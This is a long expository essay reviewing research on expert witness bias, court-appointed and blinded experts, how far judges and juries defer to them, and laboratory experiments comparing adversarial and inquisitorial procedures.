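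The experiment doesn't show which part of being hired caused the drift. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a psychologist's summary of a review by Murrie and Boccaccini, lists three candidates: loyalty to a team, the habit of looking for evidence that confirms what one expects, and money. A neutral appointment should deal with loyalty and money. But if experts drift because they hear one side's account first and then look for evidence to confirm it, a court could recreate the problem by letting one party brief the court's expert before the other does.

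The experiment also had no group working for the court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Murrie suggested to PBS that court-appointed experts could reduce the bias because neither side hires them. That is a reasonable inference, but his team had not tested it.

Grantome also describes two follow-up surveys in which the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were fairly free of it themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. An expert's assurance of independence is therefore poor evidence of it, even when the assurance is sincere.

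### Replications and failures

Later experiments have often found allegiance, but less consistently. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on children's testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old who might have been abused. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes the results, although they suggest the opposite of its title. Experts planned to emphasise points that helped their own side only when the interview had no glaring faults. When the police had asked highly leading questions, experts on both sides concentrated on the interview's weaknesses. Their ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality didn't depend significantly on who had hired them.

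Students who played experts in a similar case also favoured the side that had hired them, in three experiments with 143, 139 and 123 participants. Telling them to consider arguments for and against the allegation did not remove the effect (Sauerland et al., 2020, *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions*). *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that another team used the same materials and found no allegiance effect.

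Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment included a neutral group. They gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous allegation of child abuse, each with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of the allegation's credibility was about 20 for the defence's experts, 27 for the alleged victim's and 28 for the court's, but these differences were not statistically significant. The defence's experts relied more on evidence against the allegation than the alleged victim's experts, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1. The court's experts fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference.

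Together, these studies make it very likely that being hired by one side can shift an expert's judgement. The shift seems largest when the task leaves room for interpretation, and it may affect the expert's final conclusion less than the choice of which evidence to emphasise. Neutral appointment should reduce the shift, but the German results don't show a clear benefit.

Codes of conduct are a cheaper remedy. Short gave 38 people material from the defence and told some of them in writing about an expert's duty to be impartial. This reminder did not reduce their allegiance to the defence, but an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The codes in Australian courts are also backed by penalties, unlike the written reminder.

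### Testing joint testimony

The John Jay team also tested whether joint testimony makes experts less partisan (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021). They asked clinicians and advanced doctoral students to assess whether a defendant was too mentally ill to be held criminally responsible for a bank robbery. They first sorted participants by their attitudes into those who favoured the prosecution and those who favoured the defence. They then randomly assigned people from both groups to act as a traditional party expert, a party expert in a joint hearing, or a court-appointed expert.

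The participants rated the defendant's responsibility after reading the evidence, after writing a report and after testifying in a mock courtroom. Those in the joint-hearing group also wrote a joint report with their opponent before testifying. Of the 93 people who completed the first stage, 52 finished their reports and 48 testified.

Prosecution experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defence experts did (d = 1.87). With a difference that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen defence expert about 91% of the time. The gap did not shrink as the case went on. Experts in joint hearings wrote reports similar to those of traditional experts, and their testimony differed only minimally.

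The gap of 1.87 combines the participants' existing views with any effect of working for a side. Murrie's team assigned sides at random, but here the sides followed those views, as they would if lawyers had hired sympathetic experts. This makes the experiment more like real litigation, but it can't show how much of the partisanship was drift that began when the experts were hired.

Perillo and colleagues also found almost no difference between the average ratings of traditional and joint-hearing experts (d = 0.04). This is weak evidence about partisanship, because each average includes both sides. Suppose prosecution experts average 8 out of 10 and defence experts average 4. If a joint hearing moved them to 7 and 5, it would halve the gap, but the overall average would still be 6. A large gap between the sides remained under both methods, which is stronger evidence against joint hearings.

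Dropouts limit even that evidence. Almost half the participants had left before the testimony stage, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their opinions. If the 48 people who testified were spread evenly across the three roles, there were only about eight for each side in each role. A comparison that small could fail to detect an effect even if joint hearings halved the gap.

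The results for court-appointed experts are harder to interpret. The project report says that their prior leanings did not influence their ratings and that they were less biased than the other two groups, but the published article concludes that experts who initially favoured one side showed allegiance "regardless of expert testimony method". If the project report is right, people with strong leanings can set them aside when they work for the court, which would be a powerful argument for appointment. But the group was so small that failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

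The experiment counts against the strong claim that writing a report and testifying beside a colleague makes partisan experts neutral. It leaves open whether a joint hearing makes experts somewhat less partisan when they have a reputation to protect and may face the same colleague again. It also didn't measure whether a judge or jury understood the dispute better, which is the main benefit that Downes and Rares claim for joint hearings.

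### Why judges may see more candour

Judges who use joint sessions often have the impression that they make experts less partisan. Expert Institute quotes McClellan's remark that "you can feel the release of the tension" in the courtroom, and most of the tribunal members Downes surveyed thought the evidence was more objective.

These impressions and the experiment could both be accurate. A judge sees an expert's manner and concessions, while Perillo and colleagues also asked for the expert's underlying opinion. An expert can speak more calmly and concede minor points without changing that opinion. Two experts may also move closer to agreement because they discover they were answering different questions, as in the Cassimatis case, rather than because either has become less partisan.

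Judges also never hear what the same experts would have said if they had testified separately. To settle this, researchers would need to randomly assign experts to a side and a method of testimony, with one group appointed by the court. They should record each expert's private opinion before anyone hires them, after a lawyer briefs them, after the experts' meeting and after the hearing. The first two opinions would separate disagreement that existed before hiring from any later shift toward the hiring side, and the last two would show whether the meeting or the hearing reduced either.

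A study testing whether joint testimony makes experts less partisan would have to be much larger than Perillo's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that joint testimony had halved a gap of 1.87 standard deviations between the two sides' experts, researchers would need about 144 party experts, or 36 for each side under each method. If the original gap were 0.7, as in Murrie's experiment, they would need about 1,000, although having each expert assess several cases would reduce that number.

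Courts could run a simpler test by randomly assigning valuation disputes to joint or separate testimony. Comparing the experts' valuations with later sale prices would show whether experts who moved closer to agreement also became more accurate.

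## How far judges and juries follow a neutral expert

If a judge or jury simply adopts a court-appointed expert's conclusion, whoever chose the expert has in effect decided the case. A federal judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case." The committee that drafted the American rule on court appointment warned that these experts acquire "an aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled".

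### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Cecil and Willging wrote to all 537 active federal trial judges and received 431 replies. Only 86 of the judges had ever appointed an expert, and 45 of those had done so just once. Altogether they had made about 225 appointments. Of the judges who gave an opinion, 87% thought court-appointed experts could help in some cases, so hostility to the idea doesn't explain the low number.

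The researchers interviewed 81 judges, including 18 who had never appointed an expert, and asked why appointments were so rare. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such an unusual step | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral | 14 |
| Difficulty paying the expert | 14 |
| Noticing the need too late | 13 |
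| Not knowing the procedure | 11 |

The cases that judges considered suitable are themselves rare. Judges most often named patent disputes, which made up only 96 of the 9,263 civil cases that federal courts finished during or after trial in the year to June 1990.

A judge who realizes late that a case needs a neutral expert has a particular problem if there is a jury. The parties seldom suggest a neutral expert (the judge raised the idea in 54 of 61 cases), and the judge may not learn how far apart the parties' own experts are until the trial is about to start. The judge can pause for a few weeks to find someone when sitting alone, but can't easily keep a jury waiting. Of the roughly 20 appointments judges made just before or during a trial, only one involved a jury.

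Payment is a problem because a lawyer has to ask a client to pay for another expert, whose testimony may lose the client the case.

Lawyers who resist a neutral expert seem to expect the court to follow the expert's advice. One judge said that plaintiffs objected because a neutral expert would reduce the value of their case. About a third of the judges who had appointed an expert only once had also threatened to appoint one to encourage a settlement. Such a threat would have little force if lawyers thought the court might ignore the expert.

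### What courts did with the advice

Cecil and Willging asked the judges who had appointed experts whether the outcome on the disputed issue had matched the expert's advice. They received 58 answers.

| How the issue came out | Cases |
|---|---|
| In line with the expert's advice | 51 |
| The expert's information shaped the outcome together with other information | 3 |
| The expert explained the issues but gave no advice | 2 |
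| Not in line with the advice | 2 |

Neither judge in the last row rejected the expert's science. One ruled that the plaintiff had not met the legal burden of proof, and the other chose a remedy on legal grounds.

Only seven of the 51 cases were jury trials. Judges who had appointed several experts recalled five more jury trials, and in nine of the twelve the neutral expert seemed to dominate. In the most dramatic case, many workers claimed that their working conditions had injured them, and a court-appointed physician examined them all. The jurors knew that the court had appointed the physician, and they followed the physician's finding on every worker, sometimes ruling for the worker and sometimes for the defendant.

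Judge Carl Rubin routinely appointed a medical expert when the parties' doctors flatly disagreed about whether a plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease. He later reported that juries had agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases.

Cross-examination apparently did little to reduce the experts' influence. Fifteen judges confirmed that lawyers had cross-examined the neutral expert, but none mentioned that it had flustered the expert.

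### The selection problem

These figures exaggerate the "aura", because Cecil and Willging asked only whether the outcome matched the advice, not whether the advice caused it. In 21 of the 51 matching cases, the judge volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the main one. Seven of those cases had settled, and in the other 14 the opinion had helped the judge to understand the parties' own evidence.

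The judges had also appointed experts in the cases where a neutral expert was most likely to determine the outcome. Of the 45 judges who had made one appointment, 27 described a case in which both sides had experts, often in direct conflict, and 13 described one in which at least one side had none. When the other evidence is missing or deadlocked, any credible testimony will probably settle the matter.

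The survey's nearly perfect record of agreement is compatible with fairly moderate trust in neutral experts, because it mostly covered cases in which the parties' evidence had left the judge unsure. Suppose a judge believes that a neutral expert is right 80% of the time. If the judge starts at even odds, the neutral's opinion will make the judge 80% confident in whichever side it favours, and the judge will rule for that side. But if the judge is already 90% sure that the plaintiff is right, a neutral who favours the defendant will reduce that to about 69%, and the judge will still rule for the plaintiff.

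Juries can also agree with a neutral expert because they independently drew the same conclusion from the same evidence. Live Science's *Juries Overwhelmingly Side With Doctors in Malpractice Cases* describes a review of seven studies in which law professor Philip Peters compared verdicts with independent reviewers' opinions. Juries agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time when the evidence of negligence was weak, but only about half the time when it was strong. Rubin's 13 out of 16 is 81%, so if most of his plaintiffs had weak claims, the juries might have reached similar verdicts without the court's expert. The workers' case is harder to explain this way, because the verdicts varied from worker to worker with the physician's findings.

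### Experiments with mock jurors

To measure an expert's influence, researchers need to show similar people the same trial and change only who called the expert. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated in juries and 146 were alternates who did not deliberate. The expert discussed either polygraph evidence or rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of psychological reactions to rape. The testimony was either adversarial or from a court-appointed expert, and either one-sided or balanced. Another group saw the trial with no expert.

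The jurors gave no more weight to the court-appointed expert, but those who deliberated responded less to the content of the testimony when it came from that expert. This danger differs from the one the rule's drafters feared. If jurors pay less attention to whether a neutral expert presents one or both sides of the science, they are less likely to notice a slanted account.

Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, found something similar in a videotaped trial that depended mainly on an eyewitness. Ideally, an expert on memory would teach jurors to trust an identification made in good conditions and doubt one made in poor conditions. The court-appointed expert only made jurors more sceptical of the eyewitness. An expert hired by the defence made them somewhat better at distinguishing good conditions from bad, without increasing their general scepticism.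 Jurors may have taken a simple message from the neutral expert, to be careful with eyewitnesses, and missed the details that would have helped them apply it.

Neutrality had a larger effect in a car accident experiment reported in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert* (Cooper and Hall, 2000). Mock jurors heard a medical expert from each side, and some also heard one appointed by the court. Those who did sided with the court's expert in every version of the case except when that expert favoured a corporate defendant. They could simply have been siding with the majority, since the court's expert gave one side two doctors against the other's one. The exception suggests that a strong prior attitude, such as sympathy for an injured person suing a company, can outweigh a neutral expert's testimony.

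The National Science Foundation (1995), which funded research by the same team, reported that a court-appointed expert did not automatically persuade jurors more than the parties' experts did. When experts used complex language, jurors relied more on the experts' credentials than on whether the testimony was valid. Jurors also tended to see highly paid experts as hired guns.

Lay people can also reject an expert's opinion. In *You Understand, So I Understand* (2025), 61% of 396 participants disagreed with an evaluator about whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Participants agreed more often if they had read that the evaluator understood how the science worked.

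### Experts who don't know which side is asking

Robertson proposed "blind expertise" to give litigants a credible expert without waiting for a judge to appoint one. A lawyer tells an intermediary what kind of specialist the case needs and supplies a file of the facts. The intermediary finds an expert who is willing to testify for either side and passes on the file without saying who sent it. The expert writes an opinion, and the lawyer then decides whether to use it. If the lawyer uses it, the expert learns who the client is and prepares to testify, but the main opinion is already in writing.

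The lawyer can also hide an unfavourable opinion and hire an ordinary expert instead, whereas a court-appointed expert normally reports to both sides. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the method and draws on Robertson's research, says the other side will generally never know about the hidden opinion. But the lawyer can't ask the intermediary for another blind opinion, and the intermediary certifies that it consulted only one expert.

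That limit is essential. Suppose 90% of specialists hold one view, and each side asks for one blind opinion. The side with the majority view will get a favourable answer 90% of the time and the other side 10%. Lawyers will disclose only the favourable answers, so 90% of the disclosed opinions will state the majority view. If each side could secretly try up to ten experts, the minority side would find a supporter 65% of the time. Only about 61% of the disclosed opinions would then state the majority view, and the "blind" label would mislead the jury.

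Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested blind experts on 275 mock jurors who watched an online video of a medical malpractice trial. They randomly made one of the two testifying medical experts, or neither, a blind expert. When neither was blind, 46% of jurors found negligence. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called the expert and moved the average damages award by more than $100,000. An effect of that size would raise the 46% to about 63% if the plaintiff called the blind expert, or lower it to about 30% if the defendant did.

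The researchers designed the case so that the care was negligent, so a blind expert for the defence moved jurors away from the intended answer. The jurors were responding to the expert's independence, whether or not the expert was right. In real cases this would improve verdicts only if blind experts were right more often than hired ones. Robertson's procedure gives some reason to expect that, but the researchers assigned the "blind" label at random, so the experiment couldn't test it.

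A follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), found that blinding also made experts more credible when civil juries deliberated, although jurors still talked a great deal about other facts and their own values. In a criminal trial, a blinded defence expert made acquittal more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert did not similarly make conviction more likely.

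### Why courtrooms and experiments differ

The selection of cases explains part of the gap between the judges' reports and Brekke's results, and the presence of other experts may explain more of it. Cooper and Hall's jurors and Robertson and Yokum's could compare a neutral expert with hired experts in the same trial, and both groups favoured the neutral expert. Brekke's jurors heard either adversarial testimony or the court's expert, so they had less reason to think about who had paid. In most real trials with a court-appointed expert, the parties also call their own experts, so these trials are more like the experiments in which neutrality mattered.

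Court-appointed experts in real cases may also be better experts than those the parties hire. One judge told Cecil and Willging that the court's expert was "brilliant" and that both parties' experts recognised the person as an authority. Experimenters usually give the neutral and the hired expert similar credentials to isolate the effect of neutrality. In a real trial, jurors may be deferring to an eminent scientist who would have impressed them just as much as a party's witness.

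An expert's influence also depends on the question the expert answers. Rubin's experts told the jury whether the plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease, which was the issue in dispute. An expert on rape trauma syndrome or eyewitness memory can help jurors evaluate a witness but leaves them to decide what happened, so they have much more room to disagree with the verdict the expert might prefer.

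### How often civil-law judges depart from their experts

Judges in civil-law countries appoint experts routinely, so their record is less dominated by unusual cases. They are free to disagree with an expert, as a Council of Europe document confirms, but they rarely do. Timmerbeil's *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation* (2003) cites a 1986 German article that reported that judges agreed with the expert in 95% of cases.

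Newer studies mostly cover medical disputes. *Medical Liability* reviews a year of judgments by the Civil Court of Rome. Schmedes (2014) followed up 94 reports that dentists at a German university had written for courts, and could compare about 52 of them with a judgment (*Analyse von Gerichtsverfahren mit zahnärztlich-prothetischem Bezug*). *Analysis of the characteristics and risk factors affecting the judgment results* examines Chinese medical cases that went to appeal or retrial.

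| Cases | Expert opinions compared | Judges followed in full | Judges followed in part or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical liability, Rome | 260 | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Dental disputes, Germany | About 52 | All but one | One, in part |
| Medical appeals and retrials, China | 2,503 | 86.1% | 13.9% |

These judges often have little else to rely on. In Germany, where a party's private report counts only as argument, the court's expert may provide the only technical evidence. Timmerbeil adds that judges often can't check the expert's reasoning, and that lawyers question the expert politely because attacking the expert would also mean criticising the judge who appointed them. None of the studies measured how often the experts were right, so a rate of 93% could reflect good experts, uncritical judges or both.

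Judges can also depart from an expert's opinion without rejecting the medical judgement behind it. *Divergent interpretations of child abuse in legal judgments* examines 30 criminal judgments, of which 16 recorded a court-appointed physician's opinion. The physicians considered all 16 cases abuse, but the courts acquitted in three. A criminal court needs strong proof that a particular person is guilty, and a doctor's opinion that someone abused a child doesn't necessarily provide it.

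### When deference is sensible and when it is an error

A judge or jury should usually follow a neutral expert on a factual question if most of the field would give the same answer, as in the Bendectin and breast implant cases. Timmerbeil's invented example shows how following a neutral expert can go wrong. Paul develops severe pain after having his appendix removed and sues the hospital. Most specialists use a method that would identify the operation as the cause, but the judge happens to appoint Emma, a well-known supporter of a rival method that would rule it out. Emma leaves the majority's method out of her report because she thinks it might confuse the judge. When the judge asks whether other experts support her method, she truthfully answers that several do. Paul loses, although most other experts would have testified in his favour.

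The judge should instead have asked what proportion of specialists would reject Emma's method, and why, because almost any method has several supporters. If Paul's own expert could have testified beside her, the judge would at least have heard the majority's reasons. Even a judge who can't decide which method is better can see that a neutral expert has left out a widely used one. That omission is a good reason to appoint a second expert, as German law allows.

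Judges also err when they defer to an expert on a question that belongs to the court. Chinese law used to give expert conclusions more weight than some other evidence, and some judges let medical experts decide whether a hospital was at "fault", which is a legal question. According to China Justice Observer, lawmakers removed the provisions that gave this extra weight. But Ding (2019), in *How Much Do Expert Opinions Matter?*, analysed 3,619 medical negligence cases and surveyed judges, and still found that judges deferred very strongly to experts on liability. Ding also found bias in how courts selected these experts. Chen (2024), in *Medical judicial expertise*, warns that heavy reliance on medical experts can make a court's factual and legal findings contradict each other.

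American judges disagree about whether to tell a jury that the court chose the expert. One told Cecil and Willging that jurors should know, because it helps them assess credibility. Two judges disclosed the appointment but told the jury not to give the expert extra weight, and two others said they would stop lawyers from mentioning it. Hiding the appointment deprives jurors of useful information, because an expert whom neither side chose is less likely to have a slanted opinion. But jurors who are told only that an expert is neutral may assume that any other neutral expert would agree. The judge could reduce this risk by having the expert explain to the jury how far others in the field would disagree.

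How far a court follows a neutral expert is especially important when the expert's assessment is unreliable. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes a study of 150 reports on criminal responsibility by Hawaii's three-member panels, in which all three examiners agreed in only 46% of cases. At that rate, two examiners picked at random would disagree more than a third of the time, and a court that appointed only one would not see the disagreement.

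## Whether competing experts help a non-expert find the right answer

When two experts contradict each other and a jury sides with one of them, there is usually no way to find out whether the jury chose correctly. If a test could show whether contaminated water caused a plaintiff's cancer, the court would have used it. The legal scholar Shari Diamond, whom Boudreau and McCubbins quote, says researchers have no "gold standard of truth" to compare verdicts with. They can ask whether a judge would have agreed with the jury, but both might make the same mistake. Courts also don't try the same dispute twice under different procedures. Researchers have therefore turned to laboratory tasks with known answers.

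### A maths test with two advisers

Boudreau and McCubbins gave university students maths problems, each with two possible answers, from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Students had 60 seconds per problem. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank, so guessing would earn nothing on average. One group of students solved the problems alone.

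In the other groups, the researchers picked two students at random before each problem to act as advisers and showed them the correct answer. One adviser earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't. The other adviser's payments were the reverse. With the usual eleven listeners, each adviser could win or lose $5.50. The listeners knew that one adviser wanted them to be right and the other wanted them to be wrong, but not which was which. Jurors are in a similar position, since they know who hired each expert but not which side is right. Later experiments with AI debaters have a similar structure.

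In the basic version, each adviser only recommended an answer and was free to lie. In some other sessions, the researchers fined advisers for every lie. In others, they checked the advice, either always or half the time, and silently replaced false statements with true ones. They also ran sessions in which each adviser had three turns to give reasons and respond to the other, and listeners read the exchange before answering.

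The table shows estimated average earnings per problem. A listener who answered everything and got 57% right would earn 7 cents per problem, and one who got 77% right would earn 27 cents. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone solved it.

| Advice | Less skilled listeners | More skilled listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.29 | $0.02 |
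| Competing claims only | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Competing claims with reasons | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| $1 fine for each lie | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| $15 fine for each lie | $0.35 | $0.36 | $0.53 | $0.40 |
| Statements always checked | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.45 | $0.38 |
| Statements checked half the time | $0.32 | $0.29 | $0.50 | −$0.09 |

Competing claims alone did not help the less skilled listeners. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, examined how the advisers behaved in these experiments, which involved 324 students, and found that bare claims helped mainly when both advisers told the truth. Listeners who heard the same answer twice tended to trust it. This was sensible because both advisers lied about the same problem only twice. When the advisers disagreed, as opposing experts in court usually do, listeners did about as well as people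 working alone.

It made a large difference when the advisers gave reasons for their answers. In those sessions, the adviser who wanted listeners to succeed always told the truth and the other always lied, so the two always contradicted each other. Less skilled listeners still earned three times as much as they did alone. The gain must have come from the reasons, because the advisers were no more honest than before.

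But on hard problems, listeners who read the experts' reasons earned no more than those who heard only their claims. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most listeners couldn't follow the reasons, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying.

Suppose an honest adviser and a dishonest one disagree about whether 5 or 6 solves the equation 3x + 5 = 23. The honest adviser can tell listeners to substitute 6 and see that it works, which they can do even if they have forgotten how to solve equations. The dishonest adviser has no similar check to offer for 5. On a harder problem, the honest adviser may have to give a three-line argument that listeners can't distinguish from a plausible false one. This fits the economic theory of disclosure, in which opposed parties bring out the truth when the judge can verify what they produce.

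### Fines, checks and odd results

Fines and checks helped with hard problems because they made the advice more trustworthy, so listeners no longer had to understand it. A $15 fine was more than an adviser could gain by lying, but a $1 fine worked nearly as well, even though a successful lie could earn $5.50.

The researchers could fine every lie because they knew the correct answers. A court can't do the same, because it calls experts when it doesn't know the answer. It can punish perjury, but proving that an expert gave a dishonest opinion is much harder than proving that an answer is wrong. The risk of losing a good reputation may be closer to the researchers' fines, if somebody eventually exposes the error.

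Testifying under oath may not make jurors trust experts more. In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) found across many experiments, including national surveys, that telling people a claim came from testimony in court or Congress rarely changed their response significantly. The claims were political, so many people may already have made up their minds, but the result is a reason not to assume that an oath has the same effect as the laboratory fine.

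Some of the maths results are hard to explain. When the researchers checked statements half the time, listeners lost an average of 9 cents on each hard problem, which was worse than working alone. Perhaps the checks made them trust the advice more, even though half of the lies still went undetected. Adding a $1 fine for any lie the researchers caught turned the loss into an average gain of 43 cents, as one might expect, but with a $2 fine the gain was only 14 cents, for no obvious reason.

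A few estimates exceed the 50 cents that listeners could win, because they come from a statistical model rather than simple averages. Even when the researchers corrected every false statement, some listeners gave wrong answers. Students who had behaved oddly said afterwards that they had been bored, made mistakes or wanted to see what would happen.

The experiment spread 2,754 answers over 13 conditions, so relying heavily on any single figure would be unwise. The finding about reasons is more secure because it appeared again in a second version, in which advisers had to pay $1 for each reason they gave. Listeners in that version also earned much more on easy problems (41 cents) than on hard ones (12 cents).

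Real courts have some advantages over this experiment. The advisers were students who had seen the answer but might not have known why it was correct, whereas an expert should be able to explain an opinion. The listeners had one minute and couldn't ask questions, while a judge may have weeks, and lawyers to question the experts.

In other ways the experiment was easier than a trial. Every problem had a definite solution that a good student could find in a minute, which is rarely true of a dispute over the cause of a disease. The "less skilled" listeners included people who scored better than 87% of those taking the test. Many jurors would know less about epidemiology than these students knew about maths.

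### What partisan lawyers find and leave out

The advisers in the maths experiment didn't have to look for evidence. In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began a series of experiments on how lawyers gather and present evidence, and how people respond to it.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about whether a man who stabbed someone in a tavern had acted in self-defence. Students gave up points they could otherwise keep to obtain facts, and each further fact required more points than the last. The researchers told half of the students to win for a client and half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

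When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the students working for the judge. Otherwise, the number they bought did not differ significantly. Pairs of partisans gave the judge no more separate facts than neutral pairs did, and both kinds of pair presented about 18 to 20.

The procedures did change the balance of what the judge heard.

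| Lawyers | Balance of the facts they found | Balance of the facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| A partisan for the first side and a neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| A partisan for the first side and a neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

Two partisans made a weak case look stronger than the facts they had found. Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this. If all the existing evidence is evenly balanced, but the first search happens to find three times as many facts for one side as for the other, the losing lawyer's extra effort moves the picture from 25–75 to 36–64, which is closer to the truth. But if 25–75 was accurate, it moves the picture further from the truth, and the judge can't tell which has happened. In a scientific dispute where nearly all the evidence points one way, the contest would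 make the question look more open than it is.

The last two rows of the table suggest that a neutral cannot fully replace a missing opponent. The neutral lawyers presented both sides fairly, but the partisans left out almost everything unfavourable, so the facts presented overall still favoured the partisan's side. Partisans left out slightly less when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues thought this might be because eager lawyers misread some unfavourable facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel, in their 1977 review of the whole programme, suggested that the lawyers expected their opponent to reveal those facts anyway.

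In another experiment that Diamond and Zeisel describe, the researchers first biased some people by reading them a series of similar cases, most of which involved unlawful conduct. Everyone then heard 25 facts suggesting that the conduct in a new case was lawful and 25 suggesting that it was unlawful. The bias had less effect when two opposing presenters gave the facts than when a single presenter gave them all. Listeners may examine a partisan's account more critically and accept a neutral's too easily. But because the facts were evenly balanced, the experiment measured how well people resisted bias, not whether they reached a correct verdict.

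Diamond and Zeisel admired much of this work but doubted that it could show which legal system was better. A real lawyer with a weak case has other cases to work on, and may settle this one instead of searching harder for evidence. They also thought Thibaut and Walker had exaggerated the difference between the systems. In some experiments the "inquisitorial" judge learned only what the parties told him when he questioned them, which the reviewers called a parody. European lawyers also suggest evidence, and can ask questions after the judge has finished.

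### Who knows what to ask

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) came closer to measuring accuracy. In their experiment, two people argued before a referee. One of them, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose because of a discrediting fact he wanted to hide. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled the evidence and the referee stayed silent until the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

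When only the party in the wrong knew the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the truth more often and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent had a clue about that fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

A drug company might, for instance, have an unpublished clinical trial that found heart damage. If injured patients don't know the trial exists, their lawyer won't know to ask about it, and an investigator who can demand a list of every trial is more likely to find it. If a former employee tells the patients about the trial, their lawyer knows to ask about it and has a strong reason to pursue it. Rules that make each side disclose its documents before the case is heard may therefore improve accuracy as much as the questioning in court does.

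Sometimes neither procedure reveals the decisive fact. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied these cases to test Shin's argument that a judge can learn from a party's silence. The results went against Shin's argument, because inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden. The referees were ordinary people, who may not have known what to conclude from silence.

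Referees in the adversarial procedure were also more inclined to divide the money equally. An equal split avoids the largest possible mistake, but it is always wrong when one side deserves everything. Together with the law students' results, this suggests that contests can move decisions towards the middle by making the evidence look more balanced and by encouraging compromise.

### Feeling fair and being right

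Thibaut and Walker's best-known results concern fairness. In one experiment, students took part in a hypothetical case about business espionage under one of the two procedures. Diamond and Zeisel report that participants and observers favoured the adversarial version. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also chose it from several procedures, although French and German courts work differently. People preferred it even before they knew which side they would be on.

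Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when a lawyer worked for them and when they had chosen the lawyer themselves. Each raised satisfaction by about the same amount. These effects are good reasons to give people a say in their own cases, but a person who chooses a lawyer and speaks freely can still lose to a false argument.

Thibaut and Walker distinguished fairness from accuracy. In 1978 they argued that purely scientific disputes should go to an inquisitorial process outside the courts, and that adversarial trials should deal with legal disputes, where the main aim is a just division between the parties. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested whether the public sees the procedures in a similar way. People associated adversarial procedure mainly with fair treatment and inquisitorial procedure with factual accuracy. They were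 also more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure suited the purpose of the dispute. Their beliefs about accuracy could be wrong, since Sevier measured opinions of the procedures, not how often each leads to the truth.

A lawsuit over contaminated water belongs partly to both categories. Whether a solvent causes kidney cancer is a scientific question, but the people who drank the water also want a hearing. A court could let a neutral panel investigate the science and still give both sides a full chance to challenge its report.

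### Doubting every expert

Mock trials allow another kind of test. Researchers usually can't say which verdict is correct, but they can write an expert's study with or without a flaw and see whether people trust the sound version more. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of the past thirty years running such experiments, and describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

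Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case. The testimony relied on a study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. In some versions of the case, the study was sound. In others, it lacked a control group (people who hadn't seen the material), failed to rule out another explanation, or had results influenced by the experimenter's expectations. The judges were as likely to admit the flawed research as the sound research.

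Lawyers who read the same materials did no better. Of these lawyers, 95% said they would try to exclude the study, whether it was good or bad, and they questioned the good study's validity as often as that of the flawed ones. A juror can therefore learn almost nothing about a study's quality from a lawyer's objection to it.

Opposing experts know more than the lawyers do, and according to Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, they identify the flaws when asked to testify against flawed research. But jurors who heard them became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without becoming better at telling sound methods from unsound ones. These jurors tended to conclude that experts say what they are paid to say and that scientists in the field must disagree. Both conclusions can be reasonable, but neither depends on the quality of the original study, such as whether it had a control group.

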